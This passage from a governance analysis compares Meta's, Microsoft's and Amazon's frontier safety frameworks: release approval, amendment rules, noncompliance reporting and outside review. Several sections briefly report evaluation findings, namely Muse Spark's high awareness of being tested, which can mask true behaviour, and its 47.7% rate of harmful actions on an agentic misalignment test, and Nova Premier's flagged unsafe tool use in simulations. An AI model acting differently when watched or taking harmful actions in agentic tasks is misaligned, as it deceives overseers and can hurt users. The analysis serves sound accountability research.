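SB 53 and Anthropic's policy both make exceptions for reports that accuse someone who would normally receive them. Meta could add a similar exception before it starts using its protocol.

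### Outsiders test the models but not the company

External experts contribute to Meta's threat modeling and risk assessments "where appropriate", so Meta can comply without involving any. Version 2 doesn't provide for an outside compliance review, and Meta hasn't added an auditor to it since signing the White House accord, which covers external auditors.

Meta also argues that publishing a model's weights allows the wider community to inspect its capabilities independently. This can be valuable, especially because outsiders don't need Meta's permission. But it happens after release, and it wouldn't reveal whether Meta had followed its approval process. It also wasn't possible for Muse Spark, which Meta launched as a closed model.

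In practice, Meta has used outside testers and published unfavorable findings. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception and similar behavior, found that Muse Spark was more likely to recognize that it was being evaluated than any model Apollo had tested before. Safety results could be misleading if a model behaves well only because it notices the test. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness had some effect on behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested for dangerous capabilities.

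For a later version of the model, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) names four outside organizations that helped with its biological and chemical assessments: Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio. They helped model threats, design the tests and interpret the results. The work did not require them to check whether Meta's officers had followed the framework.

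### What the Muse Spark reports reveal about governance

Version 2 requires a preparedness report for each major release. Meta promises that these reports will, among other things, "detail our internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment". Three reports from 2026 show how far Meta has kept this promise.

The first report, for Muse Spark, is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Meta's launch-day announcement already referred to the report, so there may have been an earlier edition. Meta rated the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and as moderate or lower afterwards. It named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the "key decision-makers" for these ratings. The officers consulted the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended with sign-off on the ratings and agreement on the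 scope of the release.

This information is useful, and neither the 2025 framework nor xAI's frameworks would have produced it. But Meta doesn't say who gave the release final approval, which the framework leaves ambiguous, or whether anyone objected or asked for more testing.

Meta's later reports contain less about governance. In June, Meta again named both officers, in a single sentence about oversight. In July, its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reduced the governance section to one paragraph that names no officer and refers only to the framework's "oversight and decision-making processes".

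The July release was more consequential than the earlier ones because Meta offered the model to outside developers through an API, which lets them build it into their own software, and could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk before safeguards were applied. Meta may have seen no reason to repeat itself for an updated model, but it had good reason to explain more fully who had accepted the risk.

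Muse Spark's reported score on Agentic Misalignment, a test that places models in simulated situations where they could misbehave, shows why it matters who sets the limits. As an example of acceptable risk, Meta allows a model to take harmful actions in up to 50% of cases on this test. The limit applies only to models with certain advanced capabilities. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, just under the limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

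Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it set the limit before or after seeing the model's score. Meta openly called the model's rate of harmful actions "substantial", and by July it had reduced the rate to 1.1%. Even so, a limit would be more convincing if someone outside the company had to approve it.

### The postponed evaluation at Meta

Meta has openly deferred one biological assessment. It divides biological and chemical risk into three outcomes: helping less skilled people obtain known weapons, helping experts produce the most damaging known weapons, and helping experts develop new ones. In April, Meta focused on known weapons because Muse Spark was available only inside its own products. It believed the model might pose similar risks for new weapons, but put off a full assessment until "triggered by future deployments". It gave the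 same explanation for the June model.

In July, Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 available through an API. Its summary of the biological results again based the high-risk rating on the two outcomes for known weapons, and didn't explain whether the API release had triggered the full assessment Meta had deferred. Meta's framework allows testing to depend on how the company releases a model, so this doesn't show that Meta broke it. Meta ran some tests relevant to new weapons and trained the model to refuse a broad range of dangerous requests. But an outsider can't tell which kind of release would trigger the full assessment or who decides that it can wait.

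In the invented example, the product team asks to release a model three weeks before its biological evaluation is ready. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations for every model, so the team could argue that an early release wouldn't break a rule. But the two officers still have to rate the model's biological risk, and the preparedness report has to include evaluation results for each type of risk. They would have to explain the gap, redact it or misreport it.

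Meta has a better rule for cybersecurity. If a model does well on simple hacking tests, Meta treats it as high risk and won't release it until the harder tests are finished, so delaying those tests also delays the release. The framework has no equivalent rule for biology, where one would prevent the kind of delay in the example.

For the next two releases, the team could describe its changes to the model as "non-material", which would let them inherit the original model's risk rating without a new preparedness report. Meta doesn't specify who decides whether a change is material. The yearly adherence check should eventually reveal that the evaluation is missing, if the person doing the check is willing to record it. The engineer could report the problem sooner if the new protocol is in operation, but the report would go to the officers who allowed the delay.

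When the team asks to delete the requirement, both officers have to confirm the change and Meta has to publish its reasons. This is much better than xAI's arrangement, where neither text identifies anyone who must agree to a change. But by then the officers have accepted three releases without the test, and keeping the requirement would draw attention to those decisions.

Postponing an evaluation would be most dangerous if Meta planned to publish the model's weights, because it can't recall them afterwards. In August 2026, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reported that Wang had promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. The framework requires tougher testing for such a release, including attempts to train dangerous abilities into the model. Meta's April and June reports left out attackers who retrain the model, since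 users had no access to the weights. Meta would therefore need new tests before publishing the weights of a similar model, and Wang, who had already announced the release, would decide whether those tests were good enough.

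## Microsoft: corporate oversight applied to the framework

Microsoft has published two versions of its Frontier Governance Framework, in February 2025 and February 2026. Both rely mainly on structures the company already had. Senior executives approve releases, internal auditors and the board provide oversight, and employees report concerns through general company channels. The reporting provision is broad, but neither version identifies anyone who must approve amendments or commits Microsoft to an outside compliance review.

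| Provision | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Absent: "Executive Officers" or their delegates, without titles | Absent, on the same terms |
| Change approval | Absent: Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates | Absent, on the same terms |
| Noncompliance reporting | Committed: existing channels, anonymity, no retaliation | Committed, on the same terms |
| External review | Discretionary for models, absent for compliance | Discretionary for models, absent for compliance |

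Microsoft tightened some of the framework's wording in 2026, including on publishing changes, but not enough to change any grade. The 2026 version appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. In September, Microsoft began consulting the public on a Humanist Code of Conduct, which ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) describes as principles for training models from 2027. The code covers how models should behave and doesn't replace the framework.

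### How a model reaches the executives

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out two stages of testing. Microsoft first screens a model with benchmarks for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft conducts a "deeper capability assessment", which tests directly for dangerous abilities and rates each one as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must reduce any high or critical rating to medium or low before release.

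The results go to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program", or to their delegates, with a written recommendation. The recommendation has to argue that:

- Microsoft has reduced the model's risk to low or medium
- the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk
- the safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy release.

Large benefits can't make up for a high risk rating, because the recommendation must establish all three points. xAI's framework left room for that trade-off until June 2026.

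The executives or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether the recommendation reflects a "good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". This duty is useful because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. But good faith is a fairly low bar, since a team could sincerely but wrongly believe that last year's biological test results still apply to a new model. Microsoft also doesn't specify who writes the recommendation, so the developers might be making the case for their own model.

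Both versions of the framework commit Microsoft to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. Anthropic and Meta weakened similar promises in 2026, but Microsoft kept its wording. It is unclear who would order a pause during training, because the decision the framework assigns to executives is about deployment.

### What delegation does to accountability

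The framework doesn't give the executives' titles. They may well be President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott, who lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). But the framework names neither them nor the council, so someone investigating a release could only guess who was accountable. The phrase is still narrower than the "leadership team" in Meta's 2025 framework, because it ties the decision to executives who run AI governance.

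There are good reasons to allow delegation. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and its top executives couldn't have studied them all. A delegate may also understand the evidence better than they would. But very few of those products would have been new frontier models, so senior executives could probably decide on frontier models themselves.

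Microsoft sets no conditions on who can be a delegate, so the head of the product awaiting launch could both approve its release and judge whether the testing was done in good faith. The framework also doesn't require the delegate to tell the executive about the decision, and it doesn't make clear that the executive remains answerable for it. After a bad release, the executive and the delegate could each hold the other responsible.

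OpenAI's framework also lets its chief executive delegate the final decision, but outsiders know who delegated it. Cohere went further by naming the delegate's post, Chief Scientist. Microsoft could fix most of the problem by naming the post too and excluding anyone responsible for the product's launch.

### Internal audit and the board

The framework is subject to Microsoft's general corporate governance procedures, including "independent internal audit and board oversight". Both versions use this wording in place of rules written specifically for the framework.

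Relying on an existing audit department has advantages. Auditors have experience obtaining records and questioning managers, and they don't work for the team that wants to launch the model. xAI dropped its audits by risk owners after six months, but a large company is unlikely to abolish its internal audit department so easily.

But Microsoft can comply with this provision without ever auditing the framework, because "subject to" audit means only that auditors may examine it. They also have the rest of a very large company to cover, and may give a document that applies to a handful of models lower priority than cloud security or tax. A rule requiring them to check compliance every year, for example, would make them examine the framework regardless of their other priorities.

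Board oversight is just as open-ended. According to the transparency report, the company's responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. But the framework doesn't require anyone to tell directors about a disputed release or a skipped test, so Homewood and colleagues' warning about uninformed directors applies.

Microsoft also doesn't promise to publish audit findings, even in summary, so an outsider can't tell whether auditors examined the framework and found nothing wrong or never examined it.

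Outside auditors look at some of Microsoft's AI work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) cites certification against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Certification can show that a company has a working management system, but it wouldn't normally establish whether Microsoft had carried out a particular evaluation that its framework required.

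Amazon also relies on a company-wide program. The EU Code's yearly self-assessment and, from 2028, Illinois's independent audit requirement partly fill the gap for Microsoft when they apply to it.

### Reporting concerns about the framework

All Microsoft employees can report concerns about "this framework and its implementation", anonymously if they choose, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. This general reporting channel meets the definition of noncompliance reporting because it explicitly covers the framework.

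The wording covers more than breaches. An engineer could report that a required test hadn't happened or was too weak to be useful. The channel is also open to more people than SB 53 requires.

In the original framework, Microsoft (2025) wrote that employees "have the ability" to report. The new version encourages them to do so and adds that Microsoft promotes speaking up in Trust Code, its annual course on business conduct. According to the transparency report, 99% of employees completed the latest course, and responsible AI was among its most prominent topics. The report also mentions an updated whistleblower policy and process that addresses AI concerns. These measures should make employees more likely to know that a reporting channel exists, but a general course may not tell them that a postponed evaluation is worth reporting.

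The framework gives much less detail about what happens after an employee makes a report. It doesn't identify who receives the report, commit Microsoft to investigating it or provide a route to the board. Microsoft's general policy may do some of these things. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does all three. A Microsoft employee who wanted to complain about an executive's approval of a release couldn't tell from the framework whether that executive would see the complaint.

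### What "reviewed" leaves open

Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, must review "any updates to our practices" before Microsoft adopts them. The framework identifies no other post by title and lists no other duties for this one.

Microsoft doesn't specify who adopts an update, or whether they can do so over the reviewer's objection. In practice, an objection from Crampton, the company's most senior responsible AI specialist, might be enough to stop a change. But if she advised against deleting a biological evaluation and a more senior executive deleted it anyway, the company would still have followed its rule. Replacing "reviewed" with "approved" would close this gap.

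The phrase "updates to our practices" may cover more than amendments to the document. If so, Crampton would also have to review any new, looser interpretation of an existing rule. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about OpenAI's reading of its own framework, shows why such a review would be valuable. However, Microsoft may have meant only updates to the framework, because the sentence appears under that heading.

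Microsoft must now publish every material revision to its framework within 30 days of adoption. In 2025, it promised to publish updates "where appropriate" when it adopted them, so it could have kept a change private for some time. The new deadline matches SB 53's, but Microsoft doesn't repeat the statute's requirement to publish a justification.

### The change log and the longer intervals

Microsoft's change log describes the 2026 version as a one-year update that followed the completion of the EU Code and the California and New York laws. It attributes two of the changes directly to regulation and one to industry standards.

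| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Reason in the change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of how to improve the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Regulatory obligations |
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those expected to have frontier capabilities, or pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those covered by frontier AI laws, plus substantially fine-tuned models | Alignment with regulations, for the legal test |
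| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk profile | Emerging industry standards |
| Dangerous capabilities tracked | Three | Five, adding loss of control and harmful manipulation | None specific |

In the change log, Microsoft describes the first change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but doesn't mention that it halved the minimum review frequency, from every six months to once a year. California requires a review at least once a year, so the six-month schedule already satisfied the law.

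Microsoft had set itself a stricter schedule than the law later required, then relaxed it to the legal minimum. This revision looks like neither learning nor drift under Barkett and colleagues' test. A yearly discussion may be justified, especially if the six-monthly ones produced little, but Microsoft doesn't make that case.

Ending the deeper six-monthly assessments probably matters more for safety. Users and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, so an old assessment can become misleading even if the developer hasn't changed the model. Microsoft still repeats its screening of general abilities at least every six months, which could reveal some improvements, but it need not repeat the tests for biological weapons or hacking on any fixed schedule.

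The new scope should cover more large models, because the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old automatic threshold. But Microsoft no longer has to screen models that it expects to have frontier capabilities but that fall below the legal thresholds. Efficient training makes such models more likely. Because the scope now depends on legislation, lawmakers could also shrink the framework's coverage by raising a threshold, without any amendment for Crampton to review.

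Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities but hasn't defined risk levels for either. It is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. The recommendation in the approval process must show that a model's risk is low or medium, but executives have no standard for judging this for these two capabilities.

Microsoft says in its transparency report that the 2026 changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with the longer intervals and different scope in the written framework. Microsoft may have kept its old testing schedule in practice, or it may never have had a model that needed a second deeper assessment. Its practice may also have already fallen short of the 2025 text, and the revision may have changed the text to match, which would be a mild form of the process Vaughan described. The report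 doesn't give enough detail to tell.

Microsoft has rewritten its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for all its AI products, so that teams following it "arrive at the same expectations" as the framework. Staff may therefore not work from the framework at all. This should make the framework harder to ignore, because its requirements become part of ordinary product work. But requirements could also be weakened in the Standard, which Microsoft plans to update regularly, and the framework's 30-day publication rule doesn't clearly cover those updates.

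### Who decides to bring in outside evaluators

Under the 2025 framework, Microsoft involved outside experts in evaluations "as appropriate". Under the 2026 version, it engages qualified third parties "in ways that are appropriate to the risk profile of the model". They sometimes test the model themselves through an API and sometimes review tests that Microsoft has already run.

Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outsiders. This new rule is an improvement because a development team close to launch has an obvious reason to avoid an evaluator who might find a problem. Microsoft doesn't say where these experts sit in the company or whether an executive can overrule them.

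The provision is discretionary because the experts could decide that a model needs no outside evaluation. It also applies only to the deeper assessment, so a model that shows no frontier capabilities in the initial screening may never reach the experts. If outsiders only review Microsoft's test results, they can spot poor methods but may miss capabilities that the tests failed to bring out. The EU Code's rule on outside testing is stricter.

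Microsoft does use outside evaluators. In the year covered by its transparency report, it worked with ten firms that specialize in general AI risk and red teaming. Another eight firms and government institutes contributed expertise on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft also has agreements that let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test its systems. These figures cover all of Microsoft's AI products, so they don't show how many evaluations took place under the framework.

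An earlier arrangement gave OpenAI a role in release decisions. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) summarizes a Microsoft statement describing a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI that reviewed frontier models before release. Neither version of the framework mentions this board. The board included people who didn't work for Microsoft, but it was never a substitute for independent review because OpenAI was a close commercial partner.

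### Three releases without the biological test

Suppose a Microsoft team wants to release a model three weeks before its biological evaluation is ready. If screening found no frontier capabilities, the framework wouldn't require the evaluation, and the team could release the model. If screening did find them, the recommendation would have to show that the biological risk was low or medium, and the team would have no evaluation results to support that.

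A careful executive would refuse to approve the model without a biological test, but a delegate responsible for the launch might accept an earlier model's results and conclude that the team had acted in good faith. Microsoft also promises to publish the model's risk classification, so it would have to justify an untested biological rating or omit the rating, which would invite questions.

For the next two releases, the team could describe its changes as too small to affect the model's risk profile. The first assessment would still be incomplete, and the 2026 framework sets no deadline for finishing it. Under the 2025 text, another deeper assessment would have been due within six months and should have revealed the gap.

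The product engineer is in a better position than at xAI because they could report the missing test anonymously, with a promise of protection. Whether anyone acts on the report depends on general policies that the framework doesn't describe. Internal auditors might also find the problem independently if they examined the framework that year.

When the team asks to delete the requirement, Crampton has to review the request. She would probably ask why the team wanted to remove a biological test, and might then discover that Microsoft had made three releases without it. Her objection might stop the deletion, but the framework doesn't guarantee that. If Microsoft deleted the test anyway, it would have to publish the change within 30 days.

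### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which covers Microsoft's own reasoning model, doesn't mention the framework or give the model a risk rating. Several fields, including the one for the acceptable use policy, contain the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is the provider. For safety evaluations, the card refers readers to the technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which has sections on internal and independent red teaming.

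The framework may not cover MAI-Thinking-1, so the missing rating isn't necessarily a breach. The model uses about 35 billion parameters at a time, and Microsoft trained it on roughly 33.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below California's 10²⁶. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that ran for thousands of steps, so the total could be above the EU threshold.

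The 2025 framework might have covered MAI-Thinking-1 regardless of computing power, if Microsoft had been optimizing it for frontier capabilities. Microsoft defined these as performance beyond the best existing models, either by a significant margin in one general ability or across most general abilities. MAI-Thinking-1 probably wouldn't have met that definition, since Microsoft AI mainly compares it with models of similar size. But Microsoft would have had to consider whether it did, whereas the 2026 version lets the company rely on the legal thresholds. If the model card stated whether the framework applied, and why, outsiders wouldn't have to calculate it themselves.

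## Amazon: escalation without rules for amendment or noncompliance

Amazon's safety framework dates from February 2025, the month of the French summit. Its main governance rule is an escalation procedure. If tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the evaluators must tell certain senior people, and "senior leadership" decides whether to release the model. Amazon doesn't identify anyone who must approve amendments, and the framework gives employees no way to report that the company has broken it.

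| Provision | Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) |
|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Absent: posts with titles receive reports, but unnamed "senior leadership" decides |
| Change approval | Absent: Amazon will "revisit" the framework at least annually |
| Noncompliance reporting | Absent |
| External review | Committed for models, in general terms; absent for compliance |

These grades may be out of date. As of early December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have published a later version of its framework or a separate SB 53 document like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but this isn't certain.

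### Who learns that a model is dangerous

Amazon's framework sets one "critical capability threshold" in each of three areas. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its guidance could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. In cybersecurity, it would have to help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. In AI research, it would have to replace human researchers entirely.

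Before releasing a model, Amazon tests its capabilities and then its safeguards. If a result exceeds a threshold, the evaluating team must report it to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the plan to reduce the risk and must approve the safeguards. It also reviews the safeguard tests before making a "go/no-go decision".

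Outsiders can work out who two of the recipients are because Amazon gives their titles. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) identifies Schmidt as the Chief Security Officer. The senior vice president is probably Peter DeSantis. The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul* reports that Amazon put him in charge of its artificial general intelligence work in December 2025, and that it later began retiring most of its Nova models and moved resources to a new frontier-model group. A rule that refers to posts can still apply after this kind of reorganization, whereas xAI's unnamed risk owners could change without anyone outside noticing. "Legal counsel" is vaguer, since it could mean Amazon's top lawyer or a junior one assigned to the product.

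It is less clear who makes the decision. "Senior leadership" may mean the three recipients, in which case Amazon has partly identified its decision-makers. It could also mean the chief executive or a larger group. Either way, no single person is accountable for the release, and Amazon doesn't explain what happens if the leaders disagree.

One recipient, DeSantis, also runs the team whose model is in question. This is sensible because he can order the team to fix the problem, but he also has a product to sell. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* describes him presenting Amazon's newest model, Ergo, to customers in December 2026, including its speed and price.

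The Chief Security Officer is a useful counterweight because his job doesn't depend on the launch, but the framework doesn't give him a veto. His security role also doesn't guarantee that he will be cautious about releasing models. Schmidt told Observer that it was important for the industry and Western allies "to not overly constrain model production". He was speaking generally, so the remark doesn't show how he would judge a particular model.

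### What the trigger misses

The framework requires a report to these people only when a result exceeds a threshold. Amazon reviews other results "during launch processes", but doesn't specify who reviews them or whether the reviewers can stop a launch. A model just below the threshold could therefore go on sale without the Chief Security Officer hearing about it. A skipped evaluation has no result, so it can't trigger a report either.

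The problem is worse because Amazon has only one threshold in each area, and all three are high. Microsoft rates dangerous capabilities on four levels, so a model's rating can rise from low to medium before it becomes unacceptable. Amazon has no intermediate level that would alert senior leadership, so a model that could do nearly all of an AI researcher's job but still needed some human help wouldn't trigger a report.

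Someone also has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Amazon doesn't attach numbers to terms such as "material uplift" and "reliably". The evaluators probably make this judgment first, and so determine whether senior leadership hears about the model. Amazon doesn't specify whom the evaluators work for. If they work for the senior vice president who wants to launch the model, they may be reluctant to say it has crossed the threshold.

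Amazon could fix much of this by sending the Chief Security Officer every result before a launch, along with a list of any required tests the team hasn't finished.

### Nova Premier came close to the biological threshold

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* describes how Amazon applied the framework to what was then its most capable model. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues wrote the paper as members of Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team.

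Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, tested Nova Premier with 120 prompts about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways to deliver biological agents. Three experts blind-scored each response for accuracy, completeness and safety. The model answered 78 prompts directly, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this limited study that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

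Because the result was below the threshold, the framework didn't require anyone to report it to the senior vice president, the Chief Security Officer or legal counsel. They may have seen it anyway. But a security chief would want this information before a launch, because a modest improvement in the next model could supply what was missing.

Amazon also ran simulations in which testers gave several copies of a model a complex research goal and had other AI models score their behavior for problems such as unsafe use of tools. The scoring flagged behavior for review in 56% of scenarios with Nova Premier, compared with 33% for its predecessor, Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a more capable model engages in more complex interactions, which are more likely to be flagged. They report that none of the behavior crossed a critical threshold. The framework didn't require Amazon to tell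 senior leadership about such a large increase.

The paper concludes that Nova Premier was safe to release. It doesn't state who made the release decision, whether senior leadership saw the results or whether anyone objected. Meta's first report on Muse Spark at least gave the job titles of the two main decision-makers.

### What the outside testers examined

Krishna and colleagues call Nemesys and METR "independent auditors", but both examined the model, and neither had the job of checking whether Amazon had followed its framework.

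METR reviewed the evidence on automated AI research. It read complete transcripts of six engineering tasks, rescored Nova Premier's work and found that every solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference solution. It also examined logs from the simulations. METR concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and advised Amazon to repeat the tests periodically as the model changed.

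Amazon's internal security teams ran the expert cybersecurity tests. They tried to get the model to write malware that could avoid detection and to find serious flaws in older versions of open-source software. The paper doesn't name an outside reviewer for this work.

METR also noticed that safety filters were active during some of the simulations. Filters can hide what a model is able to do, so METR recommended repeating certain tests with them off. In one hacking exercise, for instance, a content filter stopped Nova Premier before it produced a working exploit.

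This matters for compliance because Amazon promises in its framework to run "maximal capability evaluations" that find the outer bounds of a model's dangerous abilities, and then to test the safeguards separately. Testing with filters on arguably mixes the two. A compliance reviewer would have had to decide whether Amazon had followed its own procedure, but METR's role was to assess the model, and it could only recommend further tests. The paper doesn't report whether Amazon carried them out.

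Amazon states in its framework that outside vendors help test its models and that it works with specialized firms and academics on risks requiring particular expertise. This counts as a commitment because Amazon doesn't qualify it with "where appropriate". Amazon used only its own staff for the expert cybersecurity tests, but the commitment is worded too generally to tell whether this broke it.

### Two people to change the code, nobody named to change the framework

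Amazon promises to revisit the framework at least annually and to update it "as necessary", including after significant technological developments. The first review was due by February 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether it happened because the framework has no change log and Amazon doesn't promise to publish the outcome.

Under the security appendix to Amazon's framework, at least two people must be involved whenever an engineer adds code to the company's systems. The framework has no comparable rule for changes to its own text, so nothing in it would prevent one executive from raising a danger threshold alone.

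The appendix also describes a security culture based on principles such as "when in doubt, escalate" and "no blame". These could encourage an employee to speak up about a missing evaluation. But Amazon presents them as security principles and does not extend them to breaches of the framework. It also does not name a recipient for complaints or offer anonymity.

The framework's closest provision to an internal compliance check is its inclusion in Amazon's Responsible AI Governance Program. This is meant to provide "Amazon-wide visibility" into, among other things, whether the company is following the framework. But the framework doesn't specify who must check compliance, how often, or what happens if they find a breach. Unlike Microsoft's framework, it doesn't mention internal audit or the board.

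Amazon's approach to safety may help explain these gaps. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* reports on a November 2026 blog post in which Garman argued that trust "isn't built by making promises about our intentions" and that companies earn it by engineering systems to control what happens. The framework has similar priorities, with three of its eight pages given to the security appendix and less than one to governance.

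Garman is right that technical controls can be more reliable than promises. A permission system keeps working even if an employee forgets the policy. Amazon could do the same for evaluations by making its release software reject any model without a complete set of test results. But it would still need a governance rule for who can override that block or change the list of required tests.

Outsiders also need a way to check that the controls work. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that Amazon's customers should consider "independent assurance" when one company supplies both the infrastructure and its security controls. She was discussing AI agents that customers run on Amazon's cloud, but the argument also applies to Amazon's safety framework, because Amazon wrote it and checks its own compliance.

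### What Amazon told the OECD

The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire on AI risk. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 31 October, describes several practices that the framework leaves out.

A central Responsible AI Governance team works with others across the company to review, update and comply with policies. Other teams write requirements for the staff who build AI products and assess how well those staff meet them. Amazon also has procedures for sorting, escalating and resolving reported incidents.

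This suggests that Amazon has more governance than its framework describes. In particular, an identifiable team has some responsibility for updates. Asked in the questionnaire when and under what circumstances policies change, Amazon cited technological advances, emerging risks and evolving best practices, but it didn't say who approves a change.

The compliance checks are also hard to assess. Amazon writes that they happen "as implementation continues to advance", which may mean that they weren't yet fully in place. They cover eight broad subjects, including fairness, privacy and transparency, so a team could do well overall even if it skipped a biological test. The incident procedures may not cover a skipped evaluation either, because it isn't obviously an incident.

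The OECD report is weaker than the framework on outside expertise. Amazon says in the report that it uses independent experts "where appropriate", which would leave their use to Amazon's discretion. Amazon could also abandon any practice that appears only in the report without amending its framework.

### Postponing the evaluation at Amazon

In the invented example, the biological evaluation needs three more weeks and the product team wants to launch now. Amazon's framework is initially stricter than Meta's or Microsoft's because it requires capability evaluations for every frontier model before deployment. Releasing the model without the biological evaluation would clearly breach it.

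The people running the launch process should notice the missing results, but the framework doesn't require them to tell the Chief Security Officer. A central security team might also intervene, because every AI project at Amazon must pass that team's "full security and safety review". But Amazon describes this review alongside penetration testing and other checks for software weaknesses, so the reviewers might not ask about biology.

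Amazon also promises to publish information about a model's safety evaluation at launch. If that information left out biological results, readers who remembered the Nova Premier paper might wonder why. The omission would be less noticeable in a short summary that didn't list the tests.

For the next two releases, the team could argue that no new evaluation was necessary. The framework requires one only before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities", and Amazon doesn't specify who decides whether an update is major. The framework also has no fixed schedule for retesting models already in use.

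The product engineer who notices the gap could follow the advice to escalate when in doubt, but might end up complaining to a manager with the same launch deadline. The engineer could also go to the governance team described in the OECD report. The framework offers no protection in either case. Legal protection is uncertain too, because if SB 53 doesn't apply to Amazon, breaking the framework doesn't violate that law, and it is harder for the engineer to claim protection for reporting a violation.

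Finally, the team asks to delete the requirement. The governance team might review the request, but the framework doesn't identify anyone who could refuse it. Unless SB 53 or a similar law applies, Amazon might not have to publicly disclose or explain the deletion. If the model falls within the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter, Amazon would have to record the change and its reasons for the European AI Office.

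### Ergo and California's compute test

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an open-weights model that users can download and modify. Amazon (2026) describes Ergo as a "frontier" model, so the framework should apply to it, even though the framework doesn't define the term. Amazon therefore had to evaluate Ergo before release and publish information about the evaluation.

The release decision is also harder for a model like Ergo. The Nova Premier paper judged Nova Premier safe with protections that included content filters and continuous monitoring. Once people run a model on their own computers, Amazon can't monitor what they do or make them use its filters.

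SB 53 covers Amazon only if the company has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb used above for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Amazon would have had to train Ergo on about 300 trillion tokens to reach the California threshold, roughly nine times as many as Microsoft used. If Amazon used as many tokens as Microsoft, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the EU's threshold.

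Ergo's initial training therefore probably didn't reach the California threshold, but the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which could have added substantially to the total. It also doesn't cover any larger model that Amazon hasn't announced, and Business Standard reports that Amazon plans to keep training larger models. Because SB 53 applies once a company starts training a large enough model, Amazon could become subject to it well before releasing that model. Published figures aren't enough to establish whether this has already happened.

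If it has, the 2025 framework probably isn't enough, because it focuses on public release, and SB 53 also requires large developers to address the risks of using their models internally. The law would also require Amazon to have an anonymous reporting channel.

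## How outside assessors grade these sections

Two nonprofits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, grade frontier safety frameworks. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. Many of the texts they graded are now out of date. Neither has a separate criterion for who must approve changes to a framework.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

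SaferAI, a risk management organization based in France, first rated AI companies in 2024. By July 2025 it was scoring them on 65 criteria (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of its method and scores twelve companies. SaferAI has since updated its online ratings, most recently in July 2026, but the figures below come from the study.

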